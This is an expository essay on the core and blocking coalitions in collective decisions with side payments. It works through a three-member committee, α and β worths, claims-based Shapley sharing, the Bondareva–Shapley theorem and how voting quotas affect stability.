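# The core and blocking coalitions in collective choice with money, and their relation to strategy-proof and efficient voting rules

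## What does it mean to block a collective decision when money can change hands?

Many groups have to make a single decision that applies to all their members, as when a legislature votes on a bill or the creditors of a bankrupt company vote on a reorganisation plan. The members usually disagree, and some have much more at stake than others. If they can pay one another, a member who would lose heavily from a decision can offer money to members who care less about it, and the offer may change the result.

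In game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which people's choices affect one another, a group of members *blocks* a proposed decision when it can secure an outcome that its members prefer. The *core* is the set of outcomes that no group can block. Members can settle on an outcome in the core because no group has a reason to overturn it, but if the core is empty, every proposal can be blocked by some group.

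Mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people whose preferences nobody else can observe, addresses a different problem: members may misstate what they want. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no single member can gain by misreporting preferences. A group would like to make stable decisions, have its members report honestly, choose the alternative worth most to them in total, and waste no money, but it cannot always do all four at once.

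### The model

A group of n members must choose one *alternative* from a list of possible collective decisions, and the chosen alternative applies to every member. Member i values alternative a at uᵢ(a), measured in money. If the status quo counts as zero, the value of a reform to a member who likes it is the most that member would pay to get it. For a member who dislikes it, the value is negative, and its size is the least compensation that member would accept for the reform.

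Members can also make *side payments* to one another in connection with the decision. The net amount that member i receives is tᵢ, and these amounts add up to zero because the money only moves within the group. An outcome consists of an alternative a and a list of these net amounts, and member i's utility from it is uᵢ(a) + tᵢ.

Economists call utility of this form *quasi-linear*. Getting richer or poorer does not change how much a member values the reform, and each additional unit of money adds one unit of utility. Utility is therefore *transferable*, meaning that any player can use money to transfer it to any other at a one-to-one rate (Serrano 2007, *Cooperative Games*).

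This is a strong assumption, since a hundred euros may matter much more to a poor member than to a rich one. Shapley and Shubik list it first among their assumptions in *The Assignment Game I*, a study of a market for houses. They thought it easiest to defend in open markets, where many people trade for money, often on behalf of others. A vote among corporate creditors fits that description fairly well, unlike a vote on a question of conscience.

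When utility is transferable, the efficient alternatives are exactly those that maximise total value. Payments sum to zero across the group, so the members' utilities in any outcome add up to their total value for the chosen alternative. Suppose alternative b is worth D more in total than alternative a. Whatever payments accompany a, the group can switch to b and set new payments that give each of the n members their old utility plus D/n. Everyone gains, so no outcome with a is efficient. If a already has the greatest total value, total utility cannot rise, so any change that raises one member's utility must lower another's.

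The argument fails without money. A low-value alternative may then survive because the people who would gain from replacing it cannot compensate those who would lose.

### A committee of three

Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, study payments that committee members promise one another before a vote. In one example, a committee of three decides by majority whether to accept a reform. The reform is worth −3 to member 1 and 2 to each of members 2 and 3, and the status quo is worth 0 to everyone. The reform's values add up to 1, so it is efficient. Without payments, members 2 and 3 vote for the reform and it passes.

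Member 1, though, would pay up to 3 to stop the reform, and member 2 gains only 2 from it. If member 1 pays 2.5 to member 2 in return for a no vote, the reform fails by two votes to one, and both are better off by 0.5 than if it had passed. Any other payment above 2 and below 3 would also make both better off.

Member 3, who had no part in the deal, falls from 2 to 0, but members 1 and 2 can ignore that loss. The reform is worth −3 + 2 = −1 to the two of them together and the status quo is worth 0, so they jointly prefer the status quo, even though it is worse for the committee as a whole.

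In Lazrak and Zhang's version the payment is a promise that falls due only if the reform fails. This has a practical advantage, because member 1 does not need to check how member 2 votes. With 2.5 to collect if the reform fails and a value of 2 if it passes, member 2 now wants it to fail. (Whether promises of this kind can also protect the reform is a separate question.)

The deal can also be blocked. The status quo is inefficient, so by the argument about the surplus D, all three members can do better by returning to the reform with suitable payments. For instance, member 3 could pay each of the others 0.9.

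| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform, no payments | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Status quo, member 1 pays 2.5 to member 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reform, member 3 pays 0.9 to each of the others | −2.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

Compared with the middle row, members 1 and 2 each gain 0.4 and member 3 gains 0.2. The same reasoning applies to any inefficient outcome, so the core can contain only efficient ones. This doesn't guarantee that every efficient outcome is in the core, or that the core contains anything. For example, the reform without payments is efficient, but members 1 and 2 can block it.

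### Blocking and the core

A *coalition* is any non-empty set of members, from a single person to the whole group, which game theorists call the *grand coalition*. A committee of three has seven coalitions. The *characteristic function* assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the total utility that S can secure for itself under stated assumptions. One number is enough because utility is transferable, so the members of S can use payments to divide the total however they like. A list of utilities is *feasible* for S if it sums to at most v(S).

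Serrano points out that this way of describing a game tacitly assumes that the people outside S cannot prevent it from getting v(S). In a committee, v(S) depends on the voting rule and on what one assumes the outsiders will do, and there is more than one reasonable way to compute it. The computation is easy for members 1 and 2 because their two votes decide the outcome under majority rule. They can pass the reform, which is worth −1 to them together, or keep the status quo, which is worth 0, so v({1,2}) = 0.

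Under the standard definition, given by Ray and Vohra (2013) in their survey *Coalition Formation*, a coalition blocks a proposed outcome if it has a feasible alternative that raises every member's payoff. Other writers require less. For example, *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023), which examines bidders who coordinate their bids, requires only that some member gains and none loses.

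When members can share money freely, the two definitions are equivalent. If member 1 had offered exactly 2, member 2 would have been indifferent and only member 1 would have gained. A slightly higher offer makes both better off. Without side payments, a winner may be unable to share the gain, so the two definitions can differ.

Definitions also differ on who belongs to the coalition. Lazrak and Zhang include only those who promise additional money, so in their terms member 1 blocks the reform alone. Here the coalition is members 1 and 2, since the deal needs both their votes.

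Transferable utility turns the search for blocking coalitions into arithmetic. Let x be a list of utilities, one for each member, and let x(S) be the sum over the members of S. Suppose first that x(S) is less than v(S). The coalition can then secure v(S), give each member what he or she had under x, and divide the difference equally. All of them gain, so S blocks x. Suppose instead that S can block x. Each of its members must then get more than before out of a total no larger than v(S), which is possible only if x(S) was smaller than v(S) to begin with. So S cannot block x exactly when

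x(S) ≥ v(S),

and x is in the core if it is feasible for the whole group and this inequality holds for every coalition. Nobody has to imagine particular bribes or bargains. In the committee, the reform without payments gives members 1 and 2 a total of −1, and they can secure 0. The shortfall of 1 is the gain that they divided when they settled on a payment of 2.5.

Shapley and Shubik apply the same test to houses. If a seller values a house at c and a buyer values it at a higher amount h, together they can secure a gain of h − c. The price does not affect their joint gain because it is only a transfer between them.

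Whether a coalition can block is less clear when the outcome already includes payments from outsiders. Suppose that the reform passes and member 3 pays 1 to member 1, which makes the utilities (−2, 2, 1). Members 1 and 2 now have 0 between them. If they defeat the reform and member 3 stops paying, they still have 0, so they gain nothing. If member 3 keeps paying, they have 1 between them, and both can be better off. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) allows for both cases. The block may take the outsiders by surprise, so that they make the payments they had planned, or they may pay the coalition nothing. Using the characteristic function means assuming that they pay nothing, because v(S) does not depend on the outcome that the coalition is abandoning.

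A more basic complaint is that blocking is short-sighted. Ray and Vohra note that the classical theory uses it only to rule out outcomes and does not usually describe what happens next. They give the example of a cartel of three firms that earn 12 each. If one firm leaves, it earns 16 and the two that stay together earn 8 each. But either of those two would then do better by leaving as well, and once all three compete separately they earn 9 each. The first firm to leave has a valid objection to the cartel but ends up worse off by acting on it. So if an outcome is in the core, no coalition has an immediate reason to object. If it is outside the core, some coalition does, but a prudent one might still choose not to act.

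### Stable agreements and honest reports

The discussion so far assumes that the members' values are known and that agreements are binding. Member 1 knows that 2.5 is enough to win over member 2, and both can rely on the agreement. Ray and Vohra explicitly set aside incomplete information and assume that a coalition can enforce whatever it agrees.

Strategy-proofness applies when each member's values are private. Under a decision rule, the members' reports, which may be votes or sums of money, determine the alternative chosen and any payments. The rule is strategy-proof if reporting honestly is always a best choice for each member acting alone, whatever the others report. This condition does not cover joint action by groups or agreements the members might make among themselves.

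A rule that adopted the reform whenever the reported values had a positive sum, with no payments, would fail the test. Member 1 could report −5 instead of −3, which would lower the sum to −1 and prevent the reform without member 1 paying anything.

Majority voting between the two alternatives passes the reform. A member's vote matters only when the other two are split, and then voting for the alternative the member prefers secures it. Majority rule is therefore strategy-proof in the three-member committee, yet members 1 and 2 can block its outcome if they can exchange money. Member 2's vote against the reform is then sincere, because the promise of 2.5 makes member 2 prefer that the reform fail.

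A rule can also fail in the opposite way, by selecting a stable outcome when reports are honest but giving a member reason to misreport. Suppose that the reform needs all three votes, and that the rule adopts it whenever the reported values have a positive sum, with payments that divide this sum equally. If everyone reports honestly, each member ends up with one third. This outcome is in the core because no smaller coalition can pass the reform, so the most any of them can secure is the status quo value of 0. Now suppose member 1 claims that the reform is worth −3.7. The reported total falls to 0.3, so the rule gives each member an apparent gain of 0.1. Members 2 and 3 pay 1.9 each, and member 1 receives 3.8. Since member 1's true loss is only 3, member 1 gains 0.8, more than the one third from honest reporting.

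### Where the core came from

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth set out the idea of blocking in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881, before game theory existed. He called a contract a "settlement" if its parties could not all agree to change it. It was a "final settlement" if, in addition, nobody could upset it by "recontract", which meant making a new contract with someone else in the market without the old partner's consent. For example, an auctioneer recontracts when he drops a deal with the last bidder to accept a higher bid. In modern terms, the parties to a settlement cannot block it together, and no coalition can block a final settlement.

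Edgeworth found that two traders dealing only with each other can reach many final settlements, and that competition narrows the range. He was thinking mainly of markets, but he remarked that some of the reasoning extended to "the political struggle for power".

Game theorists rediscovered the core in the 1950s, and accounts differ on who was first. Serrano credits Donald Gillies with rediscovering Edgeworth's notion in a 1959 article and bringing it into game theory. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* describes the core as commonly credited to both Shapley and Gillies. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds the modern version in notes that Shapley wrote in 1952 and in Gillies' thesis. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, maintains that the first definition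 was Shapley's, in 1955, and not Gillies', in 1953 or 1959. Since 1955 is later than 1953, Zhao's claim must depend on what counts as defining the core.

The vocabulary also changed. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, wrote of outcomes that no coalition can block, but Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, used "improve upon" instead. Ray and Vohra observe that "block" has been out of favour since a 1973 paper by Shapley, but they keep it because the substitutes are awkward.

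The older term "block" is more accurate than "improve upon" for a committee, because when members 1 and 2 defeat the reform, they defeat it for member 3 as well. "Improve upon" suits Edgeworth's traders, who could take the goods they owned and strike a better bargain among themselves, leaving everyone else free to trade as they pleased.

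## What can a coalition secure for itself when everyone lives with the outcome?

A committee's decision applies to every member, so a coalition cannot leave with its own decision the way Edgeworth's traders could leave with their own goods. Members 1 and 2, for example, cannot keep the status quo while member 3 gets the reform. The value a coalition S can secure for itself, v(S), therefore depends on the voting rule and on what the outsiders do.

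### What a coalition can guarantee

The most cautious assumption is that the outsiders will do as much damage as they can. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, called a coalition *α-effective* for a list of payoffs if it has a joint strategy that gives its members at least those payoffs whatever the others do. With transferable utility, the calculation yields a single number. For each way that S could vote, find the outsiders' response that leaves S with the lowest total value. S then picks the vote for which this lowest total is highest:

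v(S) = max over S's votes of [min over the outsiders' votes of S's total value].

Suppose the committee decides by majority. Member 1 alone cannot stop the other two from passing the reform, so v(1) = −3. The worst outcome for member 2 or member 3 alone is that the others keep the status quo, so v(2) = v(3) = 0. Any two members control the outcome. Members 1 and 2 would keep the status quo, as before, and so would members 1 and 3, since member 3 values the outcomes as member 2 does. Members 2 and 3 would pass the reform, which is worth 4 to them. The whole committee would also pass it, for a total of 1.

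If the reform needs all three votes, every smaller coalition has a worth of 0, because it can keep the status quo but cannot pass the reform alone.

| Coalition | v(S) under majority rule | v(S) under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | −3 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

Under majority rule, members 2 and 3 can secure more by themselves than the whole committee can. This could not happen among traders, because a larger group could always let the newcomer keep his own goods and trade as before. But member 1 loses 3 from the reform whether or not the other two take that loss into account.

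The voting rule also changes who can block. The division that gives each member one third is in the core under unanimity, but members 2 and 3 can block it under majority rule. Together they get two thirds from this division, but they could get 4 by passing the reform and paying member 1 nothing.

### What outsiders cannot prevent

In Aumann's second version, the coalition may adapt its strategy to what the outsiders do. It is *β-effective* for a list of payoffs if, for every strategy of the outsiders, it has some reply that gives its members at least those payoffs. The outsiders then cannot prevent the coalition from getting these payoffs, although the coalition may have no single strategy that guarantees them. In the formula for v(S), the maximum and the minimum swap places.

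A example from Peleg (1998), *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, shows the difference between α and β worth. Two people each wear a white or a blue shirt. Suppose the second person gains 1 if the shirts match and nothing otherwise. If this person has to commit to a colour first, the other can wear the opposite one, so the second person's α worth is 0. If the second person chooses after seeing the other's shirt, they can always match it, so their β worth is 1.

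The gap closes if people can randomise. The second person can match half the time by tossing a coin, whatever the first does, and the first can hold the second to that rate by doing the same. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to any conflict in which one side tries to raise a total and the other tries to lower it. With transferable utility, a coalition that expects the worst from outsiders is in such a conflict over its total payoff, so its α and β worths are equal as long as each side can coordinate and randomise its choices.

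Aumann showed with a small game that, without side payments, a coalition can sometimes secure more when it knows what the others will do than it can guarantee with a plan fixed in advance. Members 1 and 2 jointly choose one of two plans, and member 3 chooses one of two actions. If both sides choose their first option, member 1 gains 1 and member 2 loses 1. If both choose their second, member 1 loses 1 and member 2 gains 1. Otherwise members 1 and 2 get 0 each. They can secure 0 each if they know what member 3 will do, but no plan fixed in advance guarantees this to both. With side payments, any plan could guarantee 0 each, because their total is always 0 and the winner could compensate the loser.

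In the committee, the two versions agree even if nobody randomises. Under majority rule, either S or the outsiders hold at least two votes, and that side decides the outcome however the other side votes. Under unanimity, S can secure 0 by voting no, and a single outsider can hold S to 0 by voting no.

Aumann thought the β-core might be the more significant version, because its payoffs are exactly those of the strong Nash equilibria of the same game repeated forever. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can jointly change its strategies to its members' benefit.

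### Which alternatives a coalition can force

The number v(S) depends on both the power that the voting rule gives to S and the value that its members place on the alternatives. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, described the power separately. An *effectivity function* records, for each coalition and each set B of alternatives, whether the coalition can force the outcome to lie in B. *Beyond Ability* (2026) states the same condition formally, requiring that the coalition have a joint action that keeps the outcome in B whatever everyone else does.

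Under majority rule, any two members can force either {reform} or {status quo}. A single member can force only the set that contains both, and so has no power. Under unanimity, every member can force {status quo}, but only the full committee can force {reform}. Each set that a coalition S can force guarantees S the value of the alternative in it that is worth least to S. The α worth of S is the highest of these guaranteed values. Under majority rule, member 2 alone can force only the set with both alternatives, which are worth 2 and 0 to that member, so member 2's α worth is 0.

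Peleg proved that some procedure can produce a given effectivity function, the list of what each coalition can force, if and only if the function meets two conditions. First, a coalition that can force B must also be able to force any larger set that contains B. Second, if one coalition can force B and a separate coalition can force C, the two together must be able to force the outcome to lie in both sets. So B and C must overlap, since some alternative must win. Two separate groups in a committee can therefore never have the power to impose incompatible decisions, whereas separate groups of traders can each carry out their own plan.

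Voting rules can also spread power more finely. Under Hervé Moulin's proportional veto, which *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) examines, the number of candidates a coalition can exclude grows with its size. When n voters choose among m candidates, any k voters can exclude one fewer than mk/n rounded up. If there is one more candidate than voters, any k voters can therefore exclude k candidates. With three members and two alternatives, one member can exclude nothing and two members can exclude either alternative, as under majority rule.

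Effectivity functions have their own core, which does not involve money. *Choosing k from m* (Peleg and Peters, 2014) defines a coalition as upsetting an alternative if it can force a set B and all its members prefer every alternative in B to the original one. Under majority rule, the reform belongs to this core because only member 1 prefers the status quo, and one vote is not enough to force it. With side payments, members 1 and 2 can upset the reform even if only one of them prefers the status quo, as long as the status quo is worth more to them in total.

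### Claims that no vote backs up

If a coalition S could make the decision alone, it would get its *stand-alone claim*, c(S), which is the greatest total value that any alternative has for its members. Member 1's claim is 0, since member 1 would keep the status quo. Members 2 and 3 each have a claim of 2, and their joint claim is 4. The claims of {1,2} and {1,3} are both 0, and the whole committee's is 1.

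A coalition's guaranteed worth never exceeds its claim, since no voting rule can give it more than a free choice among the alternatives. The two are equal for members 2 and 3 under majority rule, because they have the votes to secure the 4 that they claim. Under unanimity they still claim 4 but can guarantee only 0.

It would be a mistake to put c(S) in place of v(S) in the test for blocking. Let a* be an efficient alternative, and suppose that the group adopts it without payments. Coalition S then gets the sum of its members' values for a*. Its claim is the largest such sum over all the alternatives, and a* is one of them, so

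S's total value for a* ≤ c(S).

The efficient alternative without payments therefore never gives any coalition more than its claim. If claims were threats that coalitions could carry out, a stable outcome would have to give every coalition *at least* its claim. The single members alone would need a total of at least c(1) + … + c(n), but the group has only their total value for a* to divide. Since no member values a* at more than his or her own claim, that value is enough only if a* is already everyone's favourite. In the committee, the single members claim 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, but the reform yields only 1.

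Claims are much easier to satisfy if they are treated as ceilings, so that no coalition should end up with more than it would get if it ran the committee for its own benefit. The efficient alternative without payments always meets this condition, and so do some outcomes with payments.

### Sharing according to claims

In *Social choice with transfers*, Curello and Jindani (2026) use claims to decide what compensation would be fair. In their main example, a government will build a power plant for two cities at one of two locations. Location A is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2, while location B is worth 2 to city 1 and 4 to city 2. Location A is efficient because its total value is 10, compared with 6 for location B, but city 2 can argue that it deserves compensation for giving up the location it prefers.

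The claims are 8 for city 1, 4 for city 2 and 10 for both together. Curello and Jindani treat these numbers as a game and calculate its *Shapley value*. Each player gets the change in the total claim when it joins the others, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. City 1 adds 8 if it joins first and 10 − 4 = 6 if it joins second, so it gets 7. City 2 adds 4 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so it gets 3. The plant goes to location A, and city 1 pays 1 to city 2.

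They prove that this is the only solution with six properties:

- Efficiency: the players share the greatest total value available.
- Anonymity: names do not matter.
- The dummy property: a player who gets zero in every efficient allocation before payments ends up with zero.
- Continuity: small changes in the problem cannot cause disproportionate changes in the solution.
- Additivity: settling two independent problems together gives the same result as settling them separately.
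- Monotonicity: if an alternative becomes better for one player and stays the same for the others, that player does not end up worse off.

Without monotonicity, the other five properties allow many solutions, some of which Curello and Jindani call highly unnatural. Their proof starts from a theorem by Christopher Chambers and Jerry Green, which implies that any efficient, continuous and additive solution depends only on the claims of weighted coalitions, in which some members may count for more than others. If the solution is also monotonic, it depends only on the claims of ordinary coalitions, whose members all count equally. Anonymity and the dummy property then determine how much each coalition's claim matters.

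The model and the six properties are defined without reference to coalitions, and a coalition in this model cannot achieve anything on its own. The claims follow from the fairness requirements, without assuming that anyone could enforce them.

In the committee, member 1 adds 0 to the total claim when arriving first, −2 when arriving second and 1 − 4 = −3 when arriving last. Each position is equally likely, so member 1's average is −5/3. The same calculation gives members 2 and 3 an average of 4/3 each. The reform passes, members 2 and 3 each pay 2/3, and member 1 receives 4/3, less than half of member 1's loss from the reform.

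These utilities, (−5/3, 4/3, 4/3), are within every ceiling, but they are not stable under either voting rule. Under unanimity, member 1 would do better by vetoing the reform. Under majority rule, members 1 and 2 together get −1/3 and could get 0 by keeping the status quo. Members 2 and 3 together get 8/3 and could get 4 by refusing to pay. Curello and Jindani ask what would be fair when everyone's values are known. They don't claim that the fair outcome is stable, or consider how a group could bring it about.

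Another objection to their solution is that it depends on alternatives that nobody would choose. Suppose there were a third location for the power plant, worth 0 to city 1 and 6 to city 2. The plant would still go to location A, because the new location's total of 6 is below A's total of 10. But city 2's claim would rise from 4 to 6, and the payment from city 1 would double to 2. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence who pays whom. Curello and Jindani regard sensitivity to forgone options as an advantage. European and American rules for shared energy infrastructure divide costs in proportion to benefits and ignore plans that were not pursued. What each party ends up with under these rules depends on which plan wins, which Curello and Jindani think could lead to disputes.

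A simpler scheme would give each member the value of his or her favourite alternative and divide the shortfall equally. In the committee, the favourites add up to 4 and only 1 is available, so everyone gives up 1 and the result is (−1, 1, 1). Curello and Jindani point out that this scheme violates the dummy property. If one alternative gives three players (0, 2, 0) and another gives them (0, 0, 1), player 1 is indifferent between the two but has to pay 1/3.

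### Outsiders who react

Guaranteed worth is a pessimistic measure. Under majority rule, v(2) = 0 because members 1 and 3 might vote down the reform, but member 3 gains 2 from it and has no reason to vote against it. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) objects more generally that the α version requires a coalition to guard against responses that the outsiders would not rationally choose.

*A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) surveys several replacements. In the γ version, each outsider acts separately in their own interest, while in the δ version the outsiders act together to maximise their total. Under γ, members 1 and 3 each vote for what they prefer and split, so member 2 casts the deciding vote, the reform passes and member 2 is worth 2. Under δ, members 1 and 3 defeat the reform because its combined value to them is −1, so member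 2 is worth 0.

The choice matters because a higher v(S) makes blocking easier and leaves fewer outcomes in the core. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, describe two extremes. If outsiders carry on as before, coalitions can block so easily that often no outcome is stable. If outsiders may retaliate in any way, blocking is hard and the core tends to be large. They also see a case for an assumption between these two, since a coalition must choose a feasible strategy and outsiders might reasonably face the same kind of limit.

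In the committee, any two members can decide a majority vote, so the three pairs are worth 0, 0 and 4 however the remaining member behaves. Only the worths of members 2 and 3 on their own depend on what the others do.

Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, points out that the definition of the core leaves out how a deviation affects outsiders, who may have good reason to stop the coalition from forming. In his example, three players start with payoffs of (1, 4, 1). Players 1 and 3 could leave together and get 2 each, so the starting point is not in the core. Player 2 would then be alone with 0, but could pair with player 3 so that each gets 3.

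Platt puts these players into a bargaining game that Roger Lagunoff designed in 1994. They take turns making proposals and keep their starting payoffs if no coalition forms. If player 1 proposes a pair to player 3, player 2 responds with the better offer, player 3 accepts it and player 1 gets 0. Player 1 foresees this and proposes nothing, so the starting payoffs remain and player 2 keeps 4 instead of the 3 that the offer would bring. Lagunoff had argued that only outcomes in the core could survive in his game, and Platt's example refutes this.

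Member 3 can do the same in the committee. When member 1 offers member 2 2.5 for a no vote, member 3 can promise member 2 a payment of 1 if the reform passes. Member 2 then gets 3 from the reform and votes for it, and member 3 keeps 1 instead of falling to 0. Member 1 would pay at most 3, and member 3 can always beat that. If the vote follows at once, member 1 gains nothing by approaching member 2 or, by symmetry, member 3. The reform without payments then survives even though members 1 and 2 can block it.

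Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's *bargaining set* partly accounts for such responses. A player's objection fails if someone it would hurt can form another coalition, without the objector, whose members all get at least their original payoffs and at least what the objector offered any of them. This test is too strict to protect the reform, because member 3 would have to keep the original 2 and give member 2 at least 2.5, for a total of 4.5, while the reform is worth only 4 to the two of them. A spoiler needs much less, because member 3 will accept any payoff above 0 to stop the deal.

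Platt found that other bargaining games lead to the core and only to the core, but they do it by limiting the outsiders. In some, nobody outside a proposed coalition can act until its members have answered. Others guarantee the outsiders' payoffs or prevent players from making offers that depend on what happened earlier. He doubts that such limits suit a legislature, where members can make counter-offers at any time. A decision there may last for years because someone keeps luring away potential defectors, so its survival is not evidence that it is in the core.

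## When does an unblocked outcome exist?

Under majority rule, members 1 and 2 can block the reform without payments, and the whole committee can block the status quo. The reform might still be safe with some other set of payments, and there are infinitely many to try. Simple addition rules them all out. A core outcome x must give each pair at least its worth, so

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 4.

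Each member appears in two of the three inequalities. Adding the inequalities therefore gives twice the committee's total on the left and 4 on the right, so the total must be at least 2. The reform yields only 1, so the core is empty. Serrano interprets an empty core as a sign of strong instability.

The result does not depend on how outsiders react, because the worths of the pairs do not.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

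In the 1960s Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley turned this kind of addition into a test that works for any characteristic function. The test uses *balancing weights*. Each coalition S gets a weight λ(S) of zero or more, and the weights of the coalitions containing any given member add up to 1. Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as shares of time. Each member divides one unit of time among coalitions, everyone in a coalition gives it the same share, and a coalition that runs for half the time earns half its worth.

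The theorem says that the core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable earns more than the whole group N can earn together:

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balancing weights.

In the committee, a timetable that gives each pair a weight of 1/2 uses up everyone's time. Under majority rule it earns (0 + 0 + 4)/2 = 2, which is more than 1. Under unanimity, only the whole committee has a positive worth, so no timetable can earn more than 1. The core then contains every division of 1 that gives each member at least 0.

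If all the weights are 1 or 0, the timetable splits the group into separate coalitions, which is why Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe balanced collections of coalitions as generalised partitions. In the committee, member 1 alone and members 2 and 3 together earn −3 + 4 = 1, the same as the whole committee has. The other splits earn less, so we can show that the core is empty only by using the overlapping pairs.

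Shapley and Shubik proved that a market with money passes the test if each additional unit of a good adds no more value for a trader than the one before. The traders can carry out any timetable by giving each trader the weighted average of the goods that he or she would get in the various coalitions. The group has exactly enough goods for this, and each trader values the average bundle at least as highly as the timetable requires.

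A committee cannot average in this way because one decision applies to everyone. In the timetable, members 2 and 3 have the reform for half the time, while member 1 is assumed to be in other pairs that keep the status quo. But member 1 would lose 3 whenever the reform was in force, and no coalition's value in the timetable includes that loss.

### Why the test works

One direction needs only the addition used above. Suppose that x is in the core. Every coalition gets at least its worth, so

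Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S)x(S).

On the right-hand side, member i's utility appears once for each coalition containing i, with weights that add up to 1. The right-hand side therefore equals the group's total utility, v(N), and no timetable can yield more.

For the other direction, look for the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition:

minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

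The whole group is one of the coalitions, so the minimum cannot be below v(N). If it equals v(N), the whole group's value is enough to satisfy every coalition, so the core is non-empty. If it is higher, the core is empty.

This is a linear programme, a problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Every linear programme has a partner, called its *dual*. Here the dual has one variable λ(S) ≥ 0 for each coalition's constraint and one equation for each member's utility:

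maximise Σ λ(S)v(S) subject to Σ λ(S) = 1 over the coalitions containing i, for every member i.

The variables in the dual are balancing weights, so solving it means finding the timetable that earns the most. By the duality theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value if each has a feasible solution. Both do, because large enough utilities satisfy every coalition, and a weight of 1 on the whole group with 0 on every other coalition is balanced. The smallest total utility that satisfies every coalition therefore equals the most that a timetable can earn. If no timetable earns more than v(N), this total is v(N), and the utilities that achieve it are in the core.

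Bondareva proved the theorem using linear-programming duality, and Shapley used the geometry of convex cones, according to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025). *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) derived it from the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, which connects the absence of risk-free profits in a financial market to the existence of consistent prices.

The proof also gives a measure of how far a group is from stability. In the committee, both optimal values are 2, and the utilities (−2, 2, 2) achieve the minimum. Members 2 and 3 keep their full gains, and member 1 receives compensation of 1 that would have to come from outside the committee.

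It is enough to check the timetables that use *minimal* balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. With three members, these are the splits into separate groups and the collection of all three pairs. The list grows quickly with the number of members but depends on nothing else, so the same list works for every game of that size. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, computed the lists for up to seven members. Previously, even the number of these collections was known only for up to four.

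### Dividing a fixed pot

The test is much simpler when a winning coalition takes a fixed pot of money and a losing one gets nothing. If the pot is 1, then v(S) is 1 for winning coalitions and 0 for losing ones. Game theorists call this a *simple game*. A veto player is someone who belongs to every winning coalition.

The core of a simple game is non-empty exactly when there is a veto player. To see why a veto player is necessary, suppose that x is in the core, so nobody gets less than 0. If player i is not a veto player, some winning coalition excludes i. Its members must together get at least 1, which is the total available, so i gets 0. If there were no veto players, everyone would get 0, which is impossible because the payoffs must add up to 1.

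Now suppose that there are veto players and they divide the whole pot among themselves. Every winning coalition contains all of them, so its members already have the whole pot and cannot gain by blocking. The core therefore consists of all divisions of the whole pot among the veto players.

With three members and majority rule there is no veto player, and any two members who together get less than the whole pot can take the rest from the third. A higher quota can create veto players. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an example in which four parties divide $100 million and a decision needs an 80% majority. The smallest winning coalitions are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, so a division is unblocked if A and B share all the money, in any proportion, and C and D get nothing.

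Endriss (2025), in *Stability in Coalitional Games*, gives the votes that the Treaty of Rome assigned to the six founding members of the European Community in 1957. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. If the six had used this rule to divide a fixed budget, no division would have been stable, because the others still had 13 votes without France. Higher quotas would have changed this:

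| Votes needed | Veto players | Who can share the budget in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 13 | None | Nobody, because the core is empty |
| 14 or 15 | France, Germany, Italy | These three countries |
| 16 | All except Luxembourg | These five countries |
| 17 | All six | All six countries |

Core outcomes can therefore be very unequal. When a decision needs 14 votes to pass, Belgium gets nothing in any core outcome, even though it has half as many votes as France.

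### Quotas for a reform

When a group divides a pot, a higher quota can only help stability, because fewer coalitions can win. When a group votes on a reform and keeps the status quo if the vote fails, a higher quota makes the reform harder to pass but also lets smaller coalitions defeat it. In the general version of Lazrak and Zhang's committee, the reform needs votes from κ of the n members, so n − κ + 1 votes against it are enough to defeat it.

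In a committee of five, the reform might be worth −3 to one member and 2 to each of the other four, so its total value is 5.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to defeat | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Only the reform without payments |
| 4 | 2 | Empty |
| 5 | 1 | Every division of 5 that leaves nobody below 0 |

With a quota of three, the opponent must win over two supporters to defeat the reform. The reform is worth −3 + 2 + 2 = 1 to these three members, so they have no joint reason to stop it. With a quota of four, the opponent needs only one supporter. The reform is worth −3 + 2 = −1 to these two members, so they block it unless someone compensates them. But the four supporters can pass it without the opponent, and as a group they gain by refusing to pay.

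The same reasoning works for any efficient reform whose quota κ is more than half the members but less than all of them. Any κ members can pass the reform and pay nothing to the rest, so in a core outcome every group of that size must get at least what the reform is worth to it. Every member belongs to the same number of these groups, so if one group got more than its value, another would have to get less. Each group must therefore get exactly its value. Swapping one member for another cannot change a group's net payment, so everyone's net payment is the same. Since payments sum to zero, nobody pays or receives anything.

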